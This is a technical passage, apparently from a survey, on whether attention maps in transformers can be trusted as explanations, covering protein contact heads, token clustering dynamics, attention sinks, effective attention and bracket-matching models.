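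Removing attention heads can test whether a model's output depends on them. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a version of the language model Qwen that was trained further to predict protein structures. Removing the four heads that best matched contacts lowered its accuracy by 0.16 on lDDT, a structure score that runs from 0 to 1, while removing four random heads had no effect. The contact-matching heads clearly matter to the output, but the model had learned from known structures, so the result may not apply to models trained on sequences alone.

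### Renaming the amino acids

Attention can match a Potts model exactly in a simple case, so large protein models might also find contacts from the way alignment columns vary together. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by renaming the amino acids consistently throughout a protein family. If every A becomes W and every W becomes K, for example, the columns still vary together exactly as before, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment predicts the same contacts.

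The table shows the share of each model's original top contacts that it still predicted after renaming.

| Model | All 20 letters swapped at random | Letters swapped among similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Swaps among similar amino acids change only 15 of the 20 letters, so they alter fewer positions. To correct for this, Batra and Keluskar compared changes at the same 76 positions of one protein, cytochrome c. ESM-2 kept 70% of its contacts when the new letters came from swaps among similar amino acids, but about 1% when they were random.

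The protein models clearly rely on which amino acids are present. ESM-2 may still have learned about contacts from coevolution during training, because its weights were learned with the normal alphabet, whereas the Potts model is fitted again after renaming. This explanation works less well for MSA Transformer, which receives the whole renamed alignment and could in principle find the same coevolution patterns in it.

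### When the clearest map doesn't come from the best model

In *Sampling weights at intermediate temperatures is optimal*, Ghiringhelli, Zambon and Tiana (2026) studied how the match between attention and contacts changes with a model's ability to predict sequences. They used small transformers with one or four layers, trained on artificial sequences designed to fold into the shape of a real 86-amino-acid protein.

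The researchers sampled many sets of weights for each model, with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), instead of training it once. At a low temperature T, nearly all the samples fit the training data very closely, and raising T makes sets of weights with a larger loss more common. They then averaged each model's attention over the test sequences and compared the result with the protein's contacts.

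Both models predicted hidden amino acids best at intermediate temperatures. The one-layer model's attention matched the contacts best at temperatures above that optimum. In the four-layer model, predictions worsened soon after the optimum, but the best layer's map stayed about equally informative over a wide range of temperatures.

Shrinking the embeddings also barely raised the error on new sequences, but it made the attention map much worse at predicting contacts. In the one-layer model, going from 64 numbers per token to 26 raised the error only from 0.38 to 0.40. A similar reduction in the four-layer model had the same effect.

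The mismatch also appeared in ordinary training. Models that Ghiringhelli and colleagues stopped early predicted new sequences better than models trained until they overfitted, but the overfitted models usually had more accurate contact maps. The researchers speculate that prediction is harder at higher temperatures or with larger embeddings, and that this forces attention to be more selective.

These comparisons cover small models and one protein shape. Ghiringhelli and colleagues also studied natural families, but for those they tested predictions of sequences and mutation effects, not contact maps. Still, the results show that a clear attention map and good predictions don't always go together, as the three-layer model of Rende and colleagues also showed. Training rewards only the predictions, so someone who wants to use attention to find contacts should choose the model and its heads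 by testing them on proteins of known structure, not by lowest loss.

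## Blocks and stripes that come from the architecture

Researchers can check protein maps against measured structures, but most data come without such a reference. Without one, researchers can easily mistake a pattern produced by the transformer itself for structure in the data. Repeated attention can gather scattered tokens into clusters, which can appear as squares in the map. Many heads also give most of their attention to a single token on almost any input, which appears as a stripe.

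### Tokens as moving particles

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, treated tokens as particles and layers as moments in time. Each token moves according to

dx_i/dt = Σ_j A_ij V x_j

where x_i is token i's vector, V is the value matrix and A_ij is the attention weight for the tokens' current positions. With a time step of 1, this is an ordinary attention layer that adds its output to the residual stream.

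If the value matrix V is the identity, the token vectors grow exponentially. Geshkovski and colleagues divide out this growth and show that each rescaled token moves towards the tokens it attends to. They prove where the tokens end up for several kinds of value matrix, under some conditions on the query and key matrices.

| Value matrix | Where the tokens end up |
|---|---|
| Identity | On the boundary of a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces) or at the origin, after rescaling |
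| A single largest eigenvalue, which is positive | On at most three parallel hyperplanes, after rescaling |
| Minus the identity | All at the origin |

In simulations with the identity matrix, the tokens almost always gathered at the polytope's corners, and there were usually far fewer corners than tokens. The tokens' starting positions determine the corners, so this process can sharpen groups already in the data.

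Geshkovski and colleagues also worked out the attention matrix for tokens on a line. Suppose four tokens are at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The token at 0.5 gives them weights of 0.14, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.38. If all four tokens were ten times farther from zero, the same token would give almost all its weight to the outermost token on its own side. In the limit, nearly every row has a single 1, in the column of the leftmost or rightmost token, so the map has one or two broken vertical stripes. Even evenly spaced numbers can produce two stripes, so the stripes alone don't show that the data contains two groups.

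The model leaves out multiple heads, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, and uses the same weights in every layer. The theorems also describe what happens as time goes to infinity, while real transformers have a finite number of layers.

### Clusters that last for a long time

In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) add a causal mask and keep every vector at the same length, so the tokens lie on a sphere. They prove that if the value matrix V is the identity, almost any set of tokens eventually gathers at the first token's starting position, whatever the query and key matrices. The first token never moves because it attends only to itself. Once the tokens have gathered, all the scores are equal and the map shows no groups.

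Reaching this state can take a very long time, which grows exponentially with the square root of β, a number that multiplies the scores before softmax. Larger values of β make attention sharper. In one simulation, Karagodin and colleagues placed 200 tokens uniformly at random around a circle and set β to 64. By time 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which had barely moved by time 500. These clusters didn't reflect groups in the distribution that the starting positions came from, because that distribution was uniform.

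Such clusters would appear as squares in a sorted heat map. In this simulation the queries and keys are the token vectors themselves, so a token gives about 2,500 times as much weight to an earlier token at its own position as to one 0.5 radians away.

Karagodin and colleagues predict where the clusters form by analogy with parking. Cars arrive one at a time at random places along a kerb, and each parks only if there is enough room. A token becomes a "Rényi centre" if it is farther than a set distance from every earlier centre. Attraction between tokens is strongest at a distance of about 1/√β, where β is the sharpness of attention, and quickly fades beyond that, so later tokens tend to gather around the nearest centre. On a circle, the number of centres grows in proportion to √β. Sharper attention therefore produces more clusters, and their positions depend on the order of the tokens.

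The proof of this account is incomplete. Karagodin and colleagues prove that centres far from every earlier token stay nearly still for a long time, and that other tokens gather around the centres if the centres are held in place. In simulations, free centres also collect the other tokens before the centres drift, but they don't prove this.

Clusters can also form without a causal mask. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, studied a model with no learned weights and as many dimensions as tokens. At each step, a token keeps 70% of its vector, adds 30% of the attention-weighted average of the others, and returns to its original length. Starting from random Gaussian vectors, the outcome depends on β:

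- At low β, attention is broad and all the tokens merge.
- Above a threshold, one large cluster forms alongside many small ones.
- At higher β, only small clusters remain.

The clusters stay apart because of the overlap gap, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a cluster and its nearest neighbour. Suppose 1,024 tokens in 1,024 dimensions form pairs with a gap of 0.5, and β is 1. A token's score for its partner is then at least 0.5 × √1,024 = 16 higher than its score for any other token. After softmax, the partner gets at least about 9 million times the weight of any other token, so all the other tokens together receive no more than about 0.01% of the attention. Gao and colleagues find that the lifetime of such clusters grows exponentially with β, the gap and the square root of the number of tokens.

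The simulations from random starts ran for as many steps as there were tokens, which is far more steps than most transformers have layers. The threshold also depends on the number of dimensions growing with the number of tokens. These results show that attention can create clusters from data that has none, but not how often it does so in trained models.

### Trained and untrained transformers

*Part 1* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about whether such clusters exist in trained transformers, compared models with trained weights to models with random weights. Its main measure was the share of token pairs whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

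In an untrained ALBERT, a model that applies the same layer repeatedly, this share reached 100% by about the third layer on every prompt. In the trained base model, the share was near zero after the usual 12 layers, and the tokens came together only when the experimenters applied the layer more times. The share levelled off at about 75% in an untrained GPT-2 Large, compared with at most about 16% in the trained version. Tokens therefore come together even without training, and training slowed or limited this in these models.

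The experiments also contradict part of the particle theory. In the simplest version, an energy that rises as tokens come together should increase at every layer. In every trained model it fell at least once, so some tokens must have moved apart. The post suggests that negative or complex eigenvalues of the value matrices cause this.

*Part 1* tested for groups in the attention maps themselves by treating each map as a network and calculating its Fiedler value, which is near zero when the network almost splits into separate parts. All the heads in trained GPT-2 had low values, but so did all the heads in untrained GPT-2 Large. A low value therefore doesn't show that a head has learned to keep attention within clusters.

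The causal mask caused this result. Before calculating the value, the post rescaled each map until its columns as well as its rows summed to 1. Under the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. If the first column must also sum to 1, no other token can attend to the first. The second token must then give all its weight to itself, and so on down the map. The rescaling therefore pushes any causal map towards one in which each token attends only to itself, which makes the network as disconnected as possible.

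ALBERT has no causal mask. In its untrained version, every head mixed tokens freely, with a Fiedler value of about 0.97, while some heads in the trained version had low values. Training therefore produced attention in ALBERT that separates tokens into groups. The Fiedler value measures only how separate the groups are, not whether they match topics or other groups in the text.

### Attention sinks

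An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from many others almost regardless of content, so it appears as a bright vertical stripe. Sinks explain the arrowhead patterns that made up most of Ermakov's labels for real heads. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 200 studies and found that sinks are usually tokens with little information. These include the first token and punctuation in models that predict the next token, and the markers at the start and end of a text in BERT. In image models, they are often patches of background. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token can receive the most attention in as many as 98% of heads.

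A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing. Suppose a head has nothing useful to add for some token in a text of 100 tokens. If all the scores are equal, the head adds the average of the 100 value vectors, which is usually not zero. If one token's score is 10 higher than the rest, that token receives 99.6% of the attention. If its value vector is zero, the output shrinks to about 0.4% of the average of the other value vectors. A sink with a tiny value vector therefore lets the head add almost nothing.

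A sink's usefulness doesn't explain why a particular token becomes one. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 to the first position rather than the word there. GPT-2 adds a learned vector, the query bias, to every query in a head. The dot product of this bias with a token's key raises that token's score by the same amount in every row, which produces a vertical stripe. The first feed-forward network transforms the signal for position 1 so that the first token's key closely matches the bias.

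The table shows the average attention that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position, over layers 4 to 11 of the 12-layer model.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first word's embedding | 0.561 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the signal for position 2 | 0.017 |

Many other models lack one or more of these components but still have sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures can form sinks in different ways.

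### The same stripe with two different effects

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a head can use a sink. It can avoid making an update by attending to a token whose value vector is near zero, or it can add roughly the same non-zero vector to many tokens at once, which the paper calls "broadcast". The stripe looks the same in both cases, because a heat map doesn't show the value vectors.

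If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of a token's attention and the head's output has length at most δ, the sink's value vector v_s must satisfy

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value vector. The other tokens have a total weight of at most ε, so they can add or cancel no more than εV_max. For example, if V_max is 1 and ε and δ are both 0.01, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.02.

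Fesser and colleagues trained a small model for each case. In one task, a head had to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the others. It learned to make the first kind attend to a sink token whose value vector was near zero. In the other task, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position. One layer learned to attend almost entirely to that token, whose value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens.

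Both kinds of sink also occurred in DINOv2-G, a large image model. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, many had value vectors of ordinary length, and the heads with these sinks made nearly the same update to every token.

To test what these sinks did, the researchers changed their value vectors and measured the effect on the model's final image representations. Setting the value vector to zero had little effect for the first kind of sink but a large effect for the second. For both kinds, replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector was much more disruptive than replacing it with a sink's value vector from another image. The shared update that these sinks "broadcast" was therefore mostly the same for every image rather than specific to the picture.

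Models with gates, which let a head reduce its output directly without using a sink, further support the softmax explanation. Fesser and colleagues trained image models with and without gates. The number of sinks that prevented an update fell from 0.25 per image without gates to zero with them, but the number that made a shared update rose from 0.09 to 3.80, so gates didn't remove the stripes.

### Removing sinks from vision-language models

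Vision-language models answer questions about images, and researchers often read their attention maps as a record of where the model looked. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this reading on ten models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They defined a visual sink as an image token that received at least 100 times its equal share of attention and lay outside the object in the question.

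Seven of the models had strong sinks. In all seven, the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so questions that attended to the text sink also attended to these sinks. To remove them, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the sinks' keys along this direction and left the queries and value vectors unchanged. The table shows the results on questions about small details in large photographs.

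| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Strongest image token is on the object | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 41% → 39% | 0% → 0% | 39% → 36% |

In the first four models, the attention map changed greatly but the answers hardly changed. Where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output, because their value vectors were short. Most of the attention they lost went to the text sink.

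The cleaned map is easier to read, but that doesn't mean it explains the answer. The object received no more attention than before, and became the brightest area because the sinks no longer outshone it. When Zhang and colleagues instead forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve.

The Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens often can't reach the text sink and attend to image tokens instead. These image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length, and changing their keys altered the models' output without clearing the map. An analyst therefore can't assume that a stripe is irrelevant just because it looks like a sink.

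### Controls for patterns from the architecture

#### Untrained weights

Running the same architecture with random weights tests whether a pattern needs training. If the pattern disappears, as the same-topic preference did in an untrained BERT, the architecture and the similarities already in the input aren't enough to produce it. If the pattern remains, as with the Fiedler values in GPT-2, it isn't evidence of learning. The groups may still be real, since an untrained layer can show squares when the input vectors form clusters.

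Attention in a trained model could create clusters even if the same model with random weights shows none. *Part 1* notes that attention in untrained ALBERT is nearly uniform, and in the model of Gao and colleagues, such broad attention merges all the tokens instead of splitting them into groups. Trained attention can be much sharper, so it could produce separate groups.

#### Data without clusters

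To test whether the blocks come from the architecture, an analyst can run the trained model on data that has no groups. For an experiment like that of Wang and colleagues, this could mean drawing all the points from one Gaussian with the same mean and spread as the clustered data, while keeping the prompt and the number of points the same. Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even on ungrouped data, so the analyst can instead compare how much stronger attention is within groups than between them on the two datasets. If the contrast is just as strong without clusters, the blocks in the original map aren't evidence of clusters in the data.

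The analyst should repeat every choice on the control data, including how heads are selected and how the best token order is found, so that the control also accounts for squares that come from searching through many maps. This control is harder to apply to text, because drawing words at random removes the grammar as well as the topics. *Part 1* included a simpler control, a long sequence of identical full stops, in which any pattern must come from position or the mask.

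#### Shuffled item order

Another control is to run the model on the same items in several random orders, then put each map's rows and columns back in a common order and compare the maps. Squares that follow the items can't come from position or nearness alone, while squares that stay at the same positions in the prompt probably do. The analyst has to rerun the model for each order, because rearranging a finished map doesn't change the attention weights.

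In a causal model, shuffling also places every item near the end in some orderings, where it can attend to most of the others. This provides information that the mask correction can't. Shuffling can show whether the clusters depend on which tokens came first, as they do in the simulations of Karagodin and colleagues. Shuffling suits lists of points but not ordinary text or proteins, where the order is part of the data.

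#### Removing the sink and rescaling the rows

A sink can hide real squares. Suppose the four-token example with "frog" and "algebra" gains a fifth token, to which every word gives a score of 6. The sink then takes 96% of each word's attention, leaving about 0.018 for each word in the same topic and 0.002 for each word in the other. Removing the sink's row and column and dividing each remaining row by its sum restores the original weights of 0.44 and 0.06. This always works exactly, because

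A_ij / (1 − A_is) = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{k≠s} exp(s_ik)

where s as a subscript stands for the sink. The right-hand side is the softmax of the same scores without the sink.

This control rules out groups that differ only in how much attention they give to the sink. A head can effectively switch off for some tokens by putting most of their attention on the sink. Their rows then look darker outside the stripe, even if the rest of their attention is divided among the other tokens in the same proportions as in other rows. Rescaling removes that difference. Deleting the first word from the text wouldn't work in GPT-2, because the next word would take its position and become the sink.

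Rescaling also magnifies weights that may hardly matter. If 99.9% of a token's attention goes to the sink, rescaling multiplies its other weights by 1,000, although together they have little influence on the head's output. If the sink's value vector isn't small, the rescaled map also leaves out much of what the head added to the token, though it can still help identify groups.

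## Different attention maps can compute the same thing

In the four-token example, the row for "frog" is (0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06). If the animal words have a value of 1 and the mathematical words have a value of 0, the output for "frog" is 0.88. A row of (0.88, 0, 0.12, 0) gives the same output, because the animal words still receive 88% of the attention in total.

Softmax never produces an exact zero, but small weights can take the place of zeros. If both animal words have the row (0.87, 0.01, 0.11, 0.01) and both mathematical words have (0.11, 0.01, 0.87, 0.01), all four outputs stay the same. The two squares become two short vertical bars, one under "frog" and one under "algebra". Li and colleagues found that attention could vary in the same way in their topic model, where only a topic's total attention affected the loss.

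Sometimes even the total attention to each cluster can change without changing the output. If three clusters have the values 0, 1 and 2, a token that attends only to the middle cluster has an output of 1, and so does a token that divides its attention equally between the other two.

### Counting the free directions

Attention weights are identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that the weights are not identifiable on long inputs, even if every token has a different value vector.

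Take one row of the map, a, for an input of n tokens. The head's output for that row is aV, where the rows of V are the value vectors. Adding a change x to the row leaves the output the same whenever

xV = 0

The changes that satisfy this equation form the left null space of V. If each value vector has d_v components, the equation puts at most d_v independent conditions on the n components of x. The new row must also sum to one, so the components of x must sum to zero, which is one more condition. This leaves at least

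n − d_v − 1

independent directions in which the row can change without affecting the output. BERT's heads have value vectors of 64 components, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions in every row. An input of 512 tokens leaves at least 447.

The weights must also stay positive. They all start above zero, so a small enough step in any free direction is allowed. The size of the weights that shrink limits how far the row can move. In the row (0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06), almost 0.44 can move from "toad" to "frog", but less than 0.06 can move from "calculus" to "algebra".

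Rows with nearly all their weight on one token usually can't change much without changing the output. If that weight is exactly 1, only that token can lose weight, so a different row can give the same output only if the token's value vector is a weighted average of the others.

With a causal mask, the token at position i has only i attention weights. If the value vectors have 64 components, the formula therefore guarantees a free direction only from the 66th token onwards. Earlier rows can still have free directions if some value vectors are combinations of others, as in the four-token example.

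Real value vectors may also come close to such combinations. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) examined the final layer of a pretrained language model and found that in most heads, fewer than half of the dimensions captured 90% of the variation in the value vectors. Changes to the weights that affect only the remaining dimensions would usually alter the output only slightly. The formula therefore undercounts the directions in which a row can change with little effect.

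### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the map that can't affect the output. They call what remains effective attention:

A^⊥ = A − P(A)

Here P(A) is the projection of each row of A onto the left null space. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition of V, provides perpendicular vectors u₁, …, u_k of length one that span the null space. The effective version of a row a is then

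a^⊥ = a − Σ_j (a·u_j) u_j

If the value vectors in the four-token example are (1, 0) for the animal words and (0, 1) for the mathematical ones, the null space contains the changes that move weight between two words of the same topic. Subtracting these changes turns the row (0.87, 0.01, 0.11, 0.01) back into (0.44, 0.44, 0.06, 0.06), and the two squares reappear.

If the mathematical words instead have a value vector of zero, attending to them adds nothing to the output. The effective row for "frog" is then (0.44, 0.44, 0, 0) and the row for "algebra" is (0.06, 0.06, 0, 0), so the mathematical square disappears. The rows no longer sum to one, and on other inputs some effective weights can be negative.

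#### The separator token in BERT

BERT's input includes a separator token that marks the end of each text. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that this token receives a large share of the attention in BERT's middle layers, and suggested that attending to it does nothing. Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for the same Wikipedia passages, which were up to 128 tokens long. The peak on the separator disappeared, and so did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last few layers.

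This fits the account of attention sinks with tiny value vectors. A token with a value vector of zero drops out of effective attention entirely, and on a long input, a token with a very short value vector usually almost drops out too.

On short inputs, effective attention can miss such sinks. If the value vectors are linearly independent, any change to the weights changes the output, so effective attention keeps the full weight on a sink even if its value vector is a thousandth of the usual length. Brunner and colleagues found that effective and ordinary attention were identical for passages of fewer than 64 tokens, and that the correlation between them fell as passages became longer.

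#### More blocks in the maps

Sun and Marasović tested effective attention more widely, on BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks. Effective attention reduced the weight on the separator and punctuation in most cases, but not the weight on the special token at the start of the input. Brunner and colleagues had found that attention to that token also vanished in the one example they examined closely, but they warned against generalising from it.

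They also used an image classifier, trained on 400 hand-labelled attention maps, to sort maps by shape. The table shows the percentage of maps that the classifier labelled as blocks or vertical stripes.

| Task | Blocks, ordinary | Blocks, effective | Stripes, ordinary | Stripes, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | 4.5 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 11.5 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 3.4 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
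| Does a sentence answer a question? | 4.7 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 5.1 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 4.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 13.6 |
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 38.5 | 33.8 | 17.6 | 14.6 |

In the four tasks with two input texts, blocks usually mean that tokens attend within their own text. Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention is better suited to finding the features that a model uses for its task. But the blocks may come partly from the value vectors. In the four-token example, the original weights had no squares, and the projection created them by spreading weight evenly over words with the same value vector. If tokens from the same text have similar value vectors, the projection could create blocks in BERT's maps in a similar way. The classifier was also trained on ordinary maps, so its labels for effective maps are less certain.

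### Which alternatives can a head produce?

The proof by Brunner and colleagues covers any row of positive weights that sums to one, but a head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) argues that this rules out many of the alternative weights.

The restriction concerns the rank of the score matrix QKᵀ/√d, which is the number of its rows that aren't combinations of other rows. If queries and keys have d components, the rank can't exceed d. To check an alternative map, an analyst can work backwards from its weights to the scores:

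s_ij = ln A_ij + c_i

The constant c_i can be any number, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. If the rank exceeds d for every choice of constants, the head can't produce the map.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier, whose keys had 64 components, on film reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used the method of Brunner and colleagues to construct 1,000 alternative attention maps for each. Every map required a score matrix with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

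This doesn't make the original weights unique. The researchers changed each row randomly and independently, which tends to produce a high rank, but coordinated changes can keep the rank low. The alternative map for the four-token example has two different rows, so its scores have a rank of at most 2, below the limit of 4. A head could produce it as long as "frog" and "toad" have different keys. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that alternatives within the limit exist for the scores before softmax, and they accept that the weights after softmax may not be unique either.

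They also propose changing the architecture. Shorter keys lower the permitted rank, and longer value vectors shrink the null space. In one version, they lengthened the value vectors from 64 to 512 components and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. On film reviews, the null space stayed empty up to about 380 tokens.

Neither change made the classifiers less accurate overall. With 64-component keys, accuracy on film reviews was 80.3% for the standard design and 87.7% with longer value vectors. With single-component keys, the accuracies were 88.4% and 88.8%, respectively. These were small models trained from scratch on classification, and larger language models may need longer keys.

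#### One output or the whole function

A network's behaviour on many inputs can reveal more about its attention than a single output from one head. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) studies an idealised network made of attention layers. Apart from special cases, the function that the whole network computes determines the matrix each layer uses to calculate its attention scores. This matrix combines the query and key matrices, which the function does not determine uniquely. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that rotating both in the same way, or enlarging one while shrinking the other by the same factor, leaves the combined matrix unchanged.

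In the idealised network, two models that compute the same function will therefore usually have the same attention maps. Ordinary transformers also have feed-forward layers, and two of them only need to give the same outputs on the inputs that occur in their task.

### Keeping the weights a probability distribution

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention as an explanation. Naim and Asher argue that a faithful explanation has to support the claim "if the weights had been different, the output would have been different". Free directions make such claims false, so Naim and Asher want to remove those directions. But they object to effective attention because it can contain negative weights, which are hard to read as shares of attention.

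Their version, efficient attention, removes only changes whose components sum to zero, so each row still sums to one and gives the same output. They also claim to prove that no weight can become negative, which would make every row a probability distribution.

That claim is false even for three tokens. Suppose the value vectors are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and a token gives them weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the output is 0.03. The weights can change only along the direction (1, −2, 1) without changing their sum or the output. Removing the weights' component along this direction leaves about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These new weights sum to one and give the same output, but one is negative.

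Efficient attention gives a single representative for all the rows with the same output. Naim and Asher tested it on four text-classification datasets, using older models with one attention layer instead of full transformers. Replacing the original weights with the efficient ones barely changed the predictions, as expected from the mathematics. They also compared the original weights with alternative weights that a search algorithm had chosen to imitate the original predictions. The two sets had similar efficient versions, except on the smallest dataset, where the imitation was poor.

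They then replaced each weight with one minus that weight, which changed both the efficient attention and the predictions. This shows that a large change in efficient attention can affect a prediction, but not that every change does. Efficient attention is unique for a given head output, but a classifier can give the same label for many head outputs.

### Learning to match brackets

Separately trained models can differ in their value vectors and feed-forward layers as well as their queries and keys. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much attention maps can vary between such models on one simple task. "Myopic" methods examine a single part of a model, such as one attention map or one weight matrix.

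The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The model reads the start of a string and predicts the next bracket. After "[()", the only valid closing bracket is "]", because "[" is the last unclosed bracket.

A computer program would usually solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket arrives. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket can come next. An attention map can look like this procedure if each closing bracket attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such maps in trained transformers in 2020.

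#### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer doesn't need such a map. They consider a model with two layers, in which the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. The depth is the number of brackets still open at that point. The second layer must then satisfy a balance condition:

(k_open − k_close) · (q − q′) = 0

Here k_open and k_close are the keys of a matching pair of brackets, and q and q′ are the queries of any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. The condition means that the opening bracket's score exceeds its partner's by the same amount whichever of these closing brackets is attending.

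The ratio of the two weights is therefore constant, so the value vectors can make the pair cancel out. For example, if the opening bracket always receives twice as much weight as its partner, the partner's value vector can be −2 times the opening bracket's. Only unmatched brackets then contribute to the output.

The proof that the condition is necessary inserts extra pairs of brackets. Adding "()" to a string many times doesn't change which closing bracket can come next. Suppose that each pair leaves a contribution of length 0.1 instead of cancelling, while the unmatched brackets contribute a total of length 1. After 1,000 identical pairs, the leftover contributions add up to a length of 100. The model then rescales the sum to a fixed length, which almost erases the information about the unmatched brackets. With enough pairs, the model must get some strings wrong.

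This argument requires the model to predict optimally at every length. For models that are nearly optimal on strings of length N, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version in which each pair may leave a small contribution. The upper limit on that contribution's relative size is proportional to 1/N.

They also prove the converse, that if the queries and keys satisfy the balance condition, some choice of embeddings, value vectors and feed-forward network lets the model make optimal predictions. The condition restricts differences between scores but doesn't require any token to attend to the last unmatched bracket.

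#### Why uniform attention is enough

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because all its scores are equal. Wen and colleagues show how a two-layer transformer can use uniform attention to handle bracket strings of any length, provided the transformer has a causal mask and each string starts with a special token.

The first layer finds the depth. Opening brackets have a value of 1 and closing brackets a value of −1, so their sum is the depth. Uniform attention gives the average instead of the sum, but dividing the bracket component by the start token's component recovers the depth. After "(", both components average 1/2, so the ratio is 1. After "((", the bracket component averages 2/3 and the start component 1/3, so the ratio is 2. Without the start token, both strings would have an average of 1.

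In the second layer, each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction in the value vectors, with opposite signs for the opening and closing brackets. After "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, and only that of "[" remains. The feed-forward network uses the unmatched bracket at the current depth to predict "]" as the only possible closing bracket.

Every row of this model's heat map is uniform, so the map doesn't show the bracket structure. Training can also find such a solution. When Wen and colleagues kept attention uniform and trained the other parts, accuracy was above 99%.

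### How much the maps of trained models vary

Ordinary training might favour readable solutions even though others exist. Wen and colleagues tested this with two-layer, one-head transformers trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on such strings.

They trained 40 models of each design from different random starting weights, or seeds. They compared the second-layer maps for the string "]](((())))" by summing the squared differences between corresponding cells.

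| Maps compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard models with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard models without position information | 2.27 |
| Models whose first layer gives only type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random maps | 2.85 |

The attention maps of standard models differed from one another almost as much as random maps do, and most did not resemble a stack. Restricting the first layer made the maps much more alike, and the researchers suggest this is because the restriction leaves fewer solutions for training to find. Most of these maps still didn't resemble a stack, and they changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer represented type and depth.

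Trained maps can differ more than random maps do. Random maps spread their weights over many tokens, which keeps the differences small, whereas two rows that each put all their weight on a different token differ by 2. In a further experiment with a slightly different architecture, the average difference between random maps was 3.33. For trained maps, it was 5.1 to 9.3 in the second layer and 23.6 to 25.7 in the third, but below 0.25 in the first, because attention there was close to uniform in every model.

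These models may not all have learned the same procedure. They were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned a rule that works at every length. The experiment therefore shows only that models with different maps can perform equally well on strings like those in training. The theorems show that the maps can differ even among models that are correct at every length.

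The failures on long strings also support the balance condition, since models that violated it more tended to be less accurate on those strings. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged a model from changing its predictions when balanced brackets came before the string. This reduced violations and improved accuracy on long strings. When they repeated the analysis on incomplete strings, the correlation between violations and accuracy disappeared, but the penalty still helped.

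#### Readable maps that don't describe the task

A clear attention pattern can also be unrelated to what a model does. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input, and it reached an accuracy of over 90%. Copying a token requires no information from other tokens, and the residual stream already carries the token's own embedding to the output. The model's attention map still showed tokens attending to closing brackets, which suggests a special role for them that the task doesn't require.

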